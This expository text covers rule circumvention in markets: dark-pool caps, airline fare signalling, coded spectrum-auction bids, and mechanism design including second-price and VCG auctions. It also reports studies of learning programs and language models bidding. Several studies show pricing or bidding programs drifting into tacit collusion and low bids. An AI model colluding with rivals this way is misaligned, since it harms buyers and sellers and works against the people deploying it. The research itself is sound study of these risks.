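Venues might also have kept trading in some shares just under the cap, as the cleaning robot kept its speed just under 5. Johann and colleagues looked for a cluster of shares just below the 8% cap and found no obvious sign of one. A single pool can limit its own trading, but it would need its competitors' help to control the total across all venues. Johann and colleagues thought venues were more likely to have gamed the 4% cap, which applies to each venue separately, but they didn't study it.

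### What the caps achieved

There is little evidence that the caps protected public prices, as they were meant to. Johann and colleagues found no significant change in the gap between buying and selling prices or in how many shares traders offered at the best price. On a few measures, prices became slightly less efficient. Investors seem to have expected the caps to help, because the suspended shares rose about 0.25% relative to the others when the regulator published the list. The shares lost that gain once the ban took effect.

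The ban didn't make trading noticeably more expensive for large investors either. Neumeier and colleagues measured the cost as the gap between a large order's average price and the market price when the order began. It averaged about 0.12%, or £1,200 on a £1 million order. Investors who had relied heavily on dark pools saw no significant change in this cost compared with those who hadn't, either when the ban began or when it ended.

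Periodic auctions probably explain why. While dark pools were open, an investor who sent another 10% of an order to them paid about £100 less per £1 million, and sending it to periodic auctions made no clear difference. During the ban, sending another 10% to periodic auctions was associated with a saving of about £120. The auctions may have become cheaper because traders from the dark pools were now meeting there, though Neumeier and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the venue from the effect of the orders sent to it.

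When the suspensions ended in September 2018, some of the trading that had moved did not move back. The table gives percentages of trading in the affected UK shares, covering 257 shares in the first two columns and 225 in the last two.

| Venue | Before the ban | Just after it began | Just before it ended | After it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dark pools** | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| **Periodic auctions** | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
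| **Systematic internalisers** | 24.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| **Continuous public trading** | 36.7 | 36.2 | 33.9 | 32.3 |

Periodic auctions kept about three times their original share after the ban ended. Traders had already connected to the new venues and found others to trade with there, and they still had both advantages. Like the agents in Cahyono's experiment, they continued a behaviour after the original reason for it had gone.

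The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) investigated whether traders were using periodic auctions to get around the caps. Its *Final Report Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019) drew on 33 responses from exchanges, traders and industry groups. More than half agreed that the auctions' growth was linked to the suspensions, but only about a quarter named circumvention as the main reason. Others pointed to good prices and protection from high-speed traders. Periodic auctions also grew in shares that were never subject to a suspension, from under 0.5% of trading in January 2018 to 1.08% in February 2019, so the caps can't explain all of the growth.

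### When traders don't take the closest substitute

When the 4% cap suspended dark trading in a share at one pool, very little of that trading moved to other dark pools, even though they stayed open and would seem to be the most similar alternative. Irvine and Karmaziene (2025) examined 141 of these suspensions between 2018 and 2022 in *Competing for dark trades*. Over the six months of a suspension, dark trading in the share, measured as a total for the previous 12 months, fell by about half. If trading was spread evenly over the year, a fall of that size means that dark trading in the share had almost stopped.

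This happened because a seller's order in a dark pool can't be filled unless a buyer has come to the same pool. The average share in the study could trade in 19 dark pools but traded in only 2.4 of them. A trader shut out of the leading pool couldn't know which of the others everyone else would choose. The hospitals that had to agree on a record format faced the same difficulty. When no more than two pools had been active in a share, the choice was easier, and about 7% of the lost trading moved to the second pool. Traders may also have been reluctant to set up a new arrangement for just one share and six months.

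About 12% of the lost trading went to systematic internalisers, where a client can trade without another client on the other side. Public markets showed no significant gain. Periodic auctions may have taken some of the rest, but Irvine and Karmaziene give no separate estimate for them. Even so, dark pools that looked almost identical to a regulator were poor substitutes for one another.

### A single cap

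The EU has since replaced both caps with one. ESMA's *Publication of the first single volume cap data* (2025) explains that trading venues must now suspend dark trading in a share for three months if it exceeded 7% of all EU trading in that share over the previous 12 months. The new cap counts only trades priced by reference to another market, which are the typical dark-pool trades.

The first suspensions began in October 2025 and covered 355 shares and similar securities. According to ESMA's *Call for Evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026), dark trading dipped during the first suspension period and returned to its earlier level after the second began in January. Traders didn't noticeably switch to the other waivers. But periodic auctions in the suspended securities grew, mainly at a venue run by Cboe, which also runs the largest of the affected dark pools by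 value. A company that runs both can keep customers who move from one to the other. ESMA considers this evidence preliminary because it had only a few months of data.

Between 2022 and 2025, periodic auctions' share of all trading rose from 3.1% to 6.2% and internalisers' share rose from 5.4% to 8.9%, while continuous public trading fell from about 54% to 45%. Most of this happened before the new cap took effect. One likely cause is that public exchanges must use fixed price steps, whereas periodic auctions carried out at least 40% of their transactions at prices between the steps. Dark pools accounted for too little trading to explain the decline in public trading. Capping them addresses a small part of what draws traders away from public markets and does not reduce the cost of revealing a large order.

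### Fares with a future date

US airlines had a different reason to communicate. An airline that raises a fare by itself loses passengers, so it wants to know in advance whether its competitors will follow. In the early 1990s, airlines sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, a jointly owned clearing house that passed the fares on to competitors and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. Each fare could carry footnotes, a last ticket date, and a first ticket date, before which nobody could buy it.

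Suppose an airline wants to raise a fare from $200 to $240. It files the new fare with a first ticket date two weeks away and continues to sell at $200. If its competitors file the same increase, they all start charging $240 on that date. If they don't, the airline withdraws or postpones the increase, having lost no customers.

Airlines could use footnotes to link fares on different routes. If a competitor undercut an airline on an important route, the airline could file a low fare on one of the competitor's important routes and attach the same footnote code to its fares on both routes. The competitor could infer that the second cut was a response to the first. The airline could also put a last ticket date on the low fare to signal when it was willing to end the dispute.

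The US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the clearing house in December 1992, alleging that they had used these features to negotiate prices. Two of the airlines settled at once and the others in 1994. With some exceptions, such as fares advertised to the public, the settlement barred them from announcing increases through first ticket dates and from using footnotes or codes to link fares on different routes. They could still see one another's current fares, which they had to publish to sell tickets.

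That left airlines a close substitute. An airline could raise a fare for immediate sale on a Friday evening, when few business travellers were buying, and reverse the increase on Monday if nobody had matched it. This was riskier than announcing the increase for a future date, because the airline might lose some weekend customers, but the loss was small.

Amalia Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, found that fares fell in response to the investigation and rose after the settlement. If high fares had depended on the banned signals, the settlement should have kept fares down. The airlines may have learned to coordinate without the signals. Or they may have priced cautiously during the investigation and relaxed once the case was over, in which case the threat of a larger penalty held fares down more than the rule that replaced it.

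Other events could have produced a similar pattern. American Airlines simplified and cut its fares in April 1992, which set off a price war that summer. Airlines were also losing money heavily after the recession and the Gulf War, and fares might have recovered with demand whatever the government did. The case covered most of the largest US airlines at once, so there is no equivalent of the shares just below the 8% cap. Small airlines and the routes they served are a poor comparison group, because they competed with the defendants and would have responded to their fares. The evidence fits substitution, but it can't show which substitute the airlines used or how much of the increase substitution caused.

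### Bids that named a licence

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages the US radio spectrum, has auctioned licences to mobile-phone companies and others since 1994. In its standard format, bidders compete for many local licences at once, in rounds, and bidding stays open on all of them until nobody wants to raise any bid. Early on, bidders could choose any dollar amount and see who had made each bid.

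In an auction in 1996 and 1997, US West and a smaller company, McLeod, were competing for licence 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids in the auction were in round thousands. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had been winning and in which US West had shown no interest. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that the bids were retaliation for its bidding on Rochester. It stopped bidding there and outbid US West in Iowa, so it kept those licences but paid more for them, while US West paid nothing for the bids it had used as a threat.

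Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz document this exchange in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2002). They found that only a small fraction of the bidders in that auction regularly used coded or retaliatory bids, but those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum for sale and paid significantly less for it than others did. This suggests signalling was worth a lot to the companies that used it, though it may not explain the whole discount, since those companies may have differed from the others in other ways.

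In 1998 the Department of Justice sued three bidders over coded bids, and they settled by agreeing not to use them. Such an agreement does not stop bidders from retaliating. US West could have sent the same message with round numbers, because a sudden bid on two licences it had never wanted would probably have been clear enough.

The FCC also changed the auction. From the late 1990s, bidders had to choose each bid from a short list of preset amounts, which left no spare digits for a licence number. Later, as in a large licence sale in 2008, the FCC began hiding bidders' identities until the auction was over, which makes retaliation difficult. A company in US West's position can't tell which licences its competitor is winning, so it doesn't know where to retaliate. A company in McLeod's position sees that somebody has outbid it in Iowa but can't connect this with Rochester.

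Patrick Bajari and Jungwon Yeo (2009), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, compared four auctions held under successively tighter rules. They counted retaliatory bids, jump bids (bids above the required minimum) and straightforward bids. They concluded that the tighter rules limited companies' ability to collude tacitly.

They describe this as a simple exercise with several limitations. The auctions took place over more than a decade and sold different licences to different companies, so the rules weren't the only thing that changed. Limiting bidders to a short list of amounts also rules out the largest jump bids, whether or not they were signals. And a fall in retaliation doesn't show that the winners paid competitive prices, because the companies might have needed fewer threats once they had worked out how to divide the licences.

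Bidders can coordinate without codes or threats, as Paul Klemperer's *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002) shows with a German spectrum auction from 1999. The auction offered ten blocks, and each new bid had to exceed the last by at least 10%. Mannesmann bid 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives about 20, and its main competitor, T-Mobile, understood this as an offer to take half each at the same price. T-Mobile bid 20 million on the cheaper five, and the auction ended after two rounds. Hiding the bidders' names would hardly have helped, because each company could guess who the other was.

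### Why controlling the channel worked better

The FCC's changes covered more substitutes than a ban on coded bids would. Banning one code leaves bidders free to use others, whereas preset bid amounts limit what any code can express. Hiding bidders' identities removes information bidders need for any form of retaliation.

The FCC could do this because it ran the auction. Anyone who wanted a new licence had to bid through its software, which determined what each bidder could enter and what the others could see. European regulators didn't have that control over share trading. A trader who couldn't use a dark pool could choose among other venues, whose operators competed for the business. Airlines had to show their fares to customers, so a rule that hid fares from competitors would have made tickets harder to buy.

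Restricting information has drawbacks even where it is possible. A bidder can learn from its competitors' bids what a licence is likely to be worth, and it may want to know which company would run the neighbouring network. Hiding this information can make honest bidders more cautious. The restrictions also leave the profit from collusion in place. Two companies that agreed before the auction how to divide the licences would still gain by keeping to the agreement, and neither would need to send a message once the bidding had begun.

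## How incentive compatibility replaces a list of prohibitions

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, works on agents' incentives directly. The designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which agents who pursue their own interests will produce it.

### Reports, outcomes and payments

Each agent knows something the designer doesn't, such as how much a licence is worth to it. Economists call this private information the agent's type. In a mechanism, each agent reports its type, truthfully or not. An outcome rule turns the reports into a decision, such as who gets the licence, and a payment rule sets what each agent pays.

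Let t be an agent's true type, r any other report it could send, and o the reports of all the other agents. The outcome is x, the agent's payment is p, and v is what the outcome is worth to the agent, given its true type. The mechanism is incentive compatible if, for each agent and for every t, r and o:

v(x(t, o), t) − p(t, o) ≥ v(x(r, o), t) − p(r, o)

The left side is the agent's payoff from an honest report, and the right side is its payoff from a false one. Economists also call this condition strategy-proofness. A weaker version requires only that honesty is best on average when the other agents are honest.

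A list of prohibitions covers only the misreports that someone thought to include. If a designer proves the inequality, which covers every r, an agent can't gain by switching to the nearest unblocked misreport, even one that nobody has ever tried.

A list of prohibitions would also be impossible to enforce. A report of 8 is honest if the agent's value is 8 and false if its value is 10. The designer can't see the value, so they can't tell when to penalise an agent for lying.

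The guarantee applies only to an agent acting alone and choosing among the reports that the rules allow, so it doesn't cover agents who coordinate their lies or an agent who enters under two names.

### Paying the second-highest bid

Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 8 and 5. In a second-price auction, they submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, the first bidder wins, pays 8 and gains 2. The table shows the first bidder's payoff from different bids when the others bid 8 and 5. The last column shows the first bidder's payoff in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid.

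| First bidder's bid | Payoff in a second-price auction | Payoff in a first-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| **12** | 2 | −2 |
| **10 (honest)** | 2 | 0 |
| **9** | 2 | 1 |
| **8.01** | 2 | 1.99 |
| **7** | 0 | 0 |

In the second-price auction, a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price the winner pays. The first bidder gains nothing by raising its bid, because it has already won. Lowering the bid changes nothing until it falls below 8, and then the bidder loses the painting. The second bidder can't gain either, because it would have to pay 10 to win something it values at 8.

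The same reasoning works for any values and bids. Let h be the highest competing bid. If a bidder's value is above h, an honest bid earns the difference, and any other bid earns either the same or nothing. If the value is below h, an honest bid earns nothing, and any other bid earns nothing or makes a loss. If the value equals h, every bid earns nothing. These three cases prove the inequality.

In the first-price auction, the first bidder does best by bidding just above 8, but it has to guess that figure. If it expects the next bid to be 7 and bids 7.50, the painting goes to someone who values it less. The auctioneer could forbid bidders to bid below their values, but a bid of 8.01 looks the same whether the bidder values the painting at 8.01 or 10. The second-price rule makes the ban unnecessary, and in this example it costs the seller almost nothing, because the first-price winner would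 have paid only 8.01.

### The revelation principle

In some mechanisms, agents do something more complicated than report a value, such as bid over many rounds. According to the revelation principle, any equilibrium outcome of such a mechanism is also an equilibrium outcome of one where agents report their types honestly.

The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium in which an agent of type t follows the strategy s(t). In a new mechanism, each agent reports a type to a computer, which plays the old mechanism for the agent using the strategy for the reported type. If an agent of type t gained by reporting r, it would also have gained in the old mechanism by playing s(r) instead of s(t), so s(t) would not have been an equilibrium strategy.

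For example, suppose three bidders in a first-price auction have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. In equilibrium, each bids two-thirds of its value. If a computer makes that calculation for them, a bidder with a value of 9 can safely report 9, and the computer bids 6. Reporting 8 would produce a bid of 5.33, which the bidder could have made in the original auction but had no reason to make.

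A designer only needs to search among honest-reporting mechanisms, because if none of them can achieve an outcome, no other mechanism can achieve it in equilibrium. But an honest-reporting mechanism may also have dishonest equilibria, and the proof assumes that agents were already playing an equilibrium, which may not be true of agents that are still learning.

### Charging agents for what they cost others

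The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to many other decisions. It selects the outcome with the highest total reported value, then charges each agent the cost it imposes on the others:

payment = (others' total value if the agent were absent) − (others' total value with the agent present)

Without the first bidder, the painting would go to someone who values it at 8. With the first bidder there, the others get nothing, so the first bidder pays 8.

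An agent's payoff is its own value for the outcome, plus everyone else's reported value, minus an amount that its report can't change. The agent therefore wants the outcome with the highest total value, and an honest report leads the mechanism to choose that outcome.

The solvent charge in the factory example depended on someone being able to measure the harm. A VCG mechanism can instead use reports from the people harmed. Suppose a factory saves 10 by dumping solvent, and a town downstream suffers harm of 6. If both report honestly, the factory dumps and pays 6. If the town exaggerates the harm to 11, the factory can't dump, but the town has to pay 10, the saving the factory loses, to avoid harm of 6.

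This arrangement has drawbacks. If the harm really were 12, the town would have to pay 10 to keep its river clean, which many people would think unfair. The factory's payment also can't go to the town as compensation, because the town could then report harm of 9 and collect an extra 3.

### Bid cycling in search advertising

Early search-advertising auctions used a payment rule that rewarded dishonest bids. Overture, later part of Yahoo, sold advertising positions beside search results and charged advertisers roughly their own bids for each click. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) studied bids from 1,000 of Overture's largest keyword markets between June 2002 and June 2003.

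Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. They outbid each other a cent at a time until the second bids $0.61. The first can't profitably go higher, so it drops to the minimum of $0.05 and keeps the second position. The other advertiser then cuts its bid to $0.06, and the climb starts again. Some advertisers used software that did this automatically. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern in the bids for most keywords.

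The cycle can cost the search engine revenue. If one position is for sale and bidding spends equal time at each price, the average bid in this example would be about $0.33, whereas a second-price auction with honest bidding would bring in $0.60. The advertiser who values the position most also spends much of the time without it.

Search engines later moved to rules based on the second-price auction, under which each advertiser pays the next-highest bid. These rules aren't incentive compatible when there are several positions, although they look it. Suppose three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 5, and the top position gets 100 clicks while the second gets 60. The table shows the first advertiser's profit when the others bid honestly.

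| First advertiser's bid | Position | Profit when paying the next bid | Profit under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 (honest)** | Top | 200 | 380 |
| **7** | Second | 300 | 300 |

Under the next-bid rule, the advertiser would pay 800 for the top position, so it does better by underbidding and taking the cheaper one. Under VCG, it would pay 620, which makes the top position worth taking. This price is the value of the clicks that the other advertisers lose because of its presence: 40 clicks worth 8 each for the second advertiser and 60 clicks worth 5 each for the third.

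Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated that VCG would have raised revenue by an average of 7% for keywords with at least ten bidders, but lowered it by an average of 34% across all keywords. They inferred each advertiser's value from its highest bid of the week, which probably understates the values and the VCG revenue. They also assumed that advertisers would bid honestly under VCG, which their data couldn't test. Still, an incentive-compatible rule can stop this kind of gaming without being the most profitable rule for the seller.

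The switch to next-bid pricing didn't end the instability. In spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes. A website's median time in the top position was 14 minutes on both Google and Yahoo. They couldn't see the bids, so some ranking changes may have had causes other than bid changes. But *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, which uses bidding records from two search engines, concludes that bidding cycles can occur under both first- and second-price rules.

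### Learning agents in auctions

A person can follow the argument for honest bidding, but a learning program has only its past payoffs to learn from. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, tested whether Q-learning programs bid competitively anyway. Two programs each valued an item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. From earlier auctions, they kept only a running estimate of what each bid was worth. In 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, average revenue ended at 0.95, the highest possible, in the second-price auction and at 0.24 in the first-price auction.

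Honest bidding is always best in a second-price auction, but discovering this can't be the whole reason the programs bid competitively. Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested auctions in which the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids. When most of the weight was on the losing bid, the programs still bid competitively, even though no single bid was best against every opponent.

Their simulations suggested that the difference between the two types of auction comes from what a program does after it wins. Suppose one program bids 0.40 and the other bids 0.30. In a first-price auction, the winner can save money by lowering its bid to 0.35, so when the two bids next match, they tend to be low. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 0.30 either way and has no reason to lower its bid. When the researchers nudged the programs towards low bids, bids fell below the competitive level in both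 types of auction.

The first-price auction also became competitive when the programs learned the lowest bid that would have won. They could then work out what every possible bid would have earned, instead of updating their estimate only for the bid they had made. Google started giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to first-price rules. The FCC instead hid information to prevent retaliation. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs had no memory of their rival's bids and couldn't retaliate, so their result doesn't show that disclosure is safe among bidders who can.

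Later work suggests that the gap between the two formats depends heavily on the software. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), the low first-price bids depended on how the programs' payoff estimates were set up. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied many features of the auctions and the software at once. With Q-learning and fixed values, the format made almost no difference. Second-price auctions raised more money from contextual bandits, which learn what bids work in different circumstances. First-price auctions raised more from pacing programs, which spread a fixed budget over many auctions. When bidders had no budget limit, the number of bidders mattered more than the format or the details of the learning.

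The result for pacing programs shows that a designer has to check what agents want, because the inequality assumes that an agent maximises its value minus its payment. A bidder with a fixed budget may do better by bidding below its value and saving the money for a cheaper item later, even in a second-price auction.

Learning can also undermine users' honesty with their own software. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied users who each tell a program what an item is worth to them and let it bid in a long series of auctions. The programs used multiplicative weights, a method that raises the probability of bids that would have earned more in the past.

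In a second-price auction where the two programs' values were 1 and 0.5, the first program learned to bid above 0.5 every time. The second program then earned nothing no matter what it bid, so bidding 0.5 was no better for it than bidding any lower amount. Its bids stayed spread out below its value, and the winner paid an average of only about 0.27.

That creates a reason to lie. A user who values the item at 0.4 and tells the program so will always lose to a rival who values it at 0.5. By claiming a value of 1, the user wins every time and gains about 0.13 per auction, and the item goes to the person who values it less. Kolumbus and Nisan found that in a first-price auction, the programs' bids settled near the second-highest value, so users did best by telling their programs the truth. The revelation principle doesn't prevent this reversal, because the computer in its proof plays an equilibrium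 strategy and these programs don't necessarily learn one.

The underlying problem is that the inequality uses "≥", so honesty is never worse than a lie but is often only equally good, and equal payoffs don't teach a learner to prefer honesty. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast their result with earlier work in which programs bid at random for a long time before they began to favour successful bids. Those programs did learn to bid honestly, presumably because some of their random bids were misreports that lowered their payoff. Their companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), warns more generally that a system's incentive properties may not hold when people use it through learning agents. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that second-price revenue can fall to zero if the agents can also pay one another.

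### Language models as bidders

Language models can read the rules, so they might recognise the best bid without practice. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had five models bid in seven types of auction. The table covers the two types in which each bidder had an independent private value. It shows how far bids were from the theoretical best, as a percentage of the average best bid. The researchers reconstructed the human figures from published experiments.

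| Bidder | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| **GPT-4o** | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 38.2% | 54.9% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Humans and three of the older models made much smaller errors under the second-price rule. Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, did badly under both rules. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, made almost no errors under either, so it didn't need the simpler rule to find the best bid. But its accuracy in the first-price auction doesn't mean it bid honestly there, since the best first-price bid is below the bidder's value.

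*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) examines why older models underbid in second-price auctions. The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and the most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction. GPT-4o planned to underbid in 66% of first-price auctions and 68% of second-price auctions, so the change of rule hardly affected its plans.

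The auction format made a large difference to how close the models' bids were to their values. In a clock auction, the price rises steadily and each bidder decides whether to stay in. The last one left wins and pays the price at which its final rival dropped out, so the incentives are the same as in a sealed second-price auction. GPT-4o's average bid was 3.3 below its value in the sealed auction and 0.5 below in the clock auction. For Gemma 3 27B, the gap shrank from 5.3 to 0.3.

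The clock auction has a stronger property called obvious strategy-proofness. Whenever an agent could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing with it is at least as good as the best result of departing. If an item is worth 10 to a bidder and the price is 6, leaving earns nothing, while staying until 10 can't lead to a loss. This comparison fails with a sealed bid, because an honest bid of 10 might win nothing while a bid of 9 might win at a very low price. The bidder has to compare the two bids against the same rival bids to see that 10 is never worse.

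One of the more capable models still made mistakes when the wording changed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both bid honestly under the standard description of the second-price auction. Zhu and colleagues then described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, the same rule in different words. GPT-5 was unaffected, but Claude Sonnet 5's bids differed from its value by 8.7 on average, in auctions where values ranged from 0 to 49. In many cases, it had correctly worked out the best bid for a first-price auction instead. Incentive compatibility is a property of the rules, and an agent that misunderstands them can still bid badly.

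### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

Sellers who set prices aren't reporting private information, but a designer can use the same approach by making undercutting more profitable than any form of collusion. Whether this is necessary depends partly on how the sellers' software learns.

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) identify a broad class of algorithms that don't sustain high prices. An algorithm belongs to this class if it rarely uses an action once another action has beaten it in nearly every round so far. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, some very high prices earn less than a lower price would, whatever the rival charges. When two such programs compete, both learn to avoid those prices. The next-highest prices then become inferior too, and so on. Nisan and Zerah prove that almost all the programs' prices end up close to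 the competitive level.

Q-learning programs fall outside this class because they also factor in future profits. They can learn that a price cut that raises profit today will lead to low prices tomorrow. The theorem also requires an action to be strictly worse than another in nearly every round. In a second-price auction, a low bid often earns exactly as much as an honest one, so Kolumbus and Nisan's programs could keep underbidding even though they used multiplicative weights, which belongs to the class.

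An online marketplace can choose which products to show, even though it usually can't choose its sellers' algorithms. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. The simplest rule shows buyers only the cheapest few products. If sellers compete, this pushes the displayed prices down to cost. In the 2020 version of the paper, they calculated that buyers then benefit even if the rule hides up to about 63% of the products.

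Patient sellers can still collude under this rule. Suppose two sellers share a monopoly profit of 8 a round, and the marketplace shows only the cheaper one, choosing at random if they charge the same. Each earns 4 a round on average by colluding. A seller that slightly undercuts the other earns almost 8 once, but the price war that follows reduces its profit to zero. Colluding therefore earns more if the chance of another round is always above a half. Buyers may then be worse off than with no rule, because they have fewer products to choose from and prices are still high.

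The more elaborate rule also lets a seller that cuts its price keep its extra exposure in later rounds, provided it doesn't raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. In the example, the seller could also earn nearly 8 in later rounds. A rival could punish it only with a much deeper price cut, which would be costly for the rival too. Johnson and colleagues show that this can make collusion unsustainable even among extremely patient sellers. The extra exposure lasts long enough to weaken the threat of a price war, unlike the one-off reward in the earlier price-matching example.

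Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on Q-learning programs. In the 2020 version, the simple rule lowered prices, but sometimes by too little to make up for the reduced choice. When buyers did benefit, their gains from trade sometimes rose by more than 35%. Under the more elaborate rule, the increase sometimes exceeded 75%. In the 2023 version, they also conclude that large gains may require rules that take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally. Such rules made it harder for the programs to take turns and share the profits.

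The sellers in these simulations could change only their prices. On a real marketplace, a seller could cut the listed price to gain exposure and then charge more for delivery or lower the product's quality. The marketplace would have to rank sellers by total cost and quality to avoid rewarding these substitutes for a real price cut.

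## What incentive-compatible rules cannot prevent

The proof that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction assumes that each bidder acts alone, under one name, and that the auctioneer follows the rules. Anyone who wants a better deal can still look for one by colluding with other bidders, bidding under several names or, if they run the auction, breaking its rules.

### Bidders who act together

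In the painting auction, the bidders valued the painting at 10, 8 and 5, and the first bidder paid 8. If the top two agree beforehand that the second will stay out, the price falls to 5 and the first bidder gains 5 instead of 2. The first bidder can then pay the second 1.50, which leaves each of them 1.50 better off than under honest bidding.

The second-price rule makes this agreement easy to keep because the first bidder can still safely bid its true value of 10. If the second took the money and bid anyway, it could win only by paying 10 for something it values at 8, so it has no reason to break the agreement. In a first-price auction, the first bidder would have to bid just above 5 to benefit from the agreement, and the second could then bid 5.10 and gain almost 3.

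*Bidder collusion* (2006) describes collusion as probably the most serious practical threat to auction revenue. The VCG mechanism is vulnerable too, and even bidders who would otherwise lose can profit by colluding. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, one company will pay $2 billion for a pair of licences and nothing for a single one. Two others value a single licence at $0.5 billion each, so they lose if they bid honestly. If each bids $2 billion, they win a licence each and pay nothing. This happens because VCG charges each bidder the value that the others lose by its taking part. According to their bids, the others would get a total of $2 billion without either one of the colluders, and they get the same total with it, so its charge is zero.

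With learning agents, one user may be able to arrange this alone. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* proves that the user with the highest value can set up payments to the other agents under which they learn to bid zero.

### One bidder with two names

Online, a bidder may not need a partner. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied people who bid under several names, such as different email addresses. Suppose a VCG auction offers two licences. Firm A will pay 10 for the pair and nothing for one alone, while firm B values each licence at 6.

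| How firm B bids | Payment per name | Total payment | Firm B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One name, 12 for the pair** | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 | 2 |
| **Two names, 6 for one licence each** | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 | 4 |
| **Two names, 10 for one licence each** | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 | 12 |

In each calculation, the first number is the value the other bidders could have had without that name, and the second is the value they get with it. The auctioneer counts firm B's other name as one of those bidders, so the more one name bids, the less the other pays.

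The licences still go to the firm that values them more, because firm B values the pair at 12 and firm A at 10. But firm B would also win with the same bids of 10 if it valued each licence at only 3, and the licences would then go to the firm that values them less. Overbidding is also risky for firm B. If firm A bid 18, firm B would pay 8 under each name, or 16 in total, for licences it values at 12.

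False names can increase what a bidder pays even if it doesn't overbid. Suppose the rival instead wants only one licence and values either at 5. Firm B would pay 5 for both licences under one name and 10 under two. Yokoo and colleagues proved that false names never help under VCG if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, meaning that a rise in one item's price doesn't make the others less attractive. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that a single bidder who wants a package can be enough to make false names profitable again.

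Yokoo and colleagues proved that no payment rule can make an auction of several items both resist false names and always give the items to those who value them most. To see why, suppose such an auction existed, with firm A still bidding 10 for the pair. Two separate firms that each value one licence at 6 would have to win. The auction couldn't charge either of them much more than 4, because each could claim a value just above 4 and still win. Firm B could pose as those two firms, so the auction couldn't charge it much more than 8 for bidding honestly under one name. Now take a firm that values each licence at 4.5. It should lose to firm A, since 9 is less than 10. But it can claim to value each licence at 6, pay about 8 and gain about 1, so bidding honestly isn't its best choice.

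Auctions that resist false names therefore have to give up some value. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, the worst-case total value in such an auction of m items is at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible, which is two-thirds with two items and a fifth with nine. The protocol in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000) accepts some loss of this kind, but in simulations it achieved more value than always selling everything as one bundle. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) notes that many of the more encouraging results assume bidders never overbid, which would rule out firm B's most profitable trick.

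### Two limits on any design

Some goals are incompatible even if nobody colludes or uses more than one identity. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this for voting in the 1970s. As *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* explains, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that always pick a single winner from at least three options. If voters can have any preferences and every option can win, then either one voter always decides the result or some voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

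Suppose two voters favour A, two favour B, and a fifth prefers C, then B, then A. The option with the most votes wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie and A wins. If the fifth voter switches to B, B wins, which that voter prefers to A. A different voting rule might fix this case, but it would fail in another.

The theorem rules out a general-purpose voting rule that makes honesty every voter's best strategy, but it doesn't show that manipulation is common or easy. It also assumes that the designer can use only votes, whereas VCG also uses payments. Even without payments, a committee choosing a speed limit can make honesty the best strategy by adopting the median of its members' stated ideals, provided each member prefers limits closer to their own ideal. A member who wants a limit below the median can't lower it by stating an even lower figure,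 and stating one above the median could only raise it.

The payments that keep both sides honest may not balance. Suppose the town downstream has a right to a clean river and the factory wants to buy permission to dump. Dumping would save the factory 10 and harm the town by 6, so both could gain from a deal. To keep them honest, VCG charges the factory the town's reported harm, 6, and pays the town the factory's reported saving, 10, which the town can't raise by exaggerating the harm. VCG therefore pays out 4 more than it collects, and somebody else has to supply the difference.

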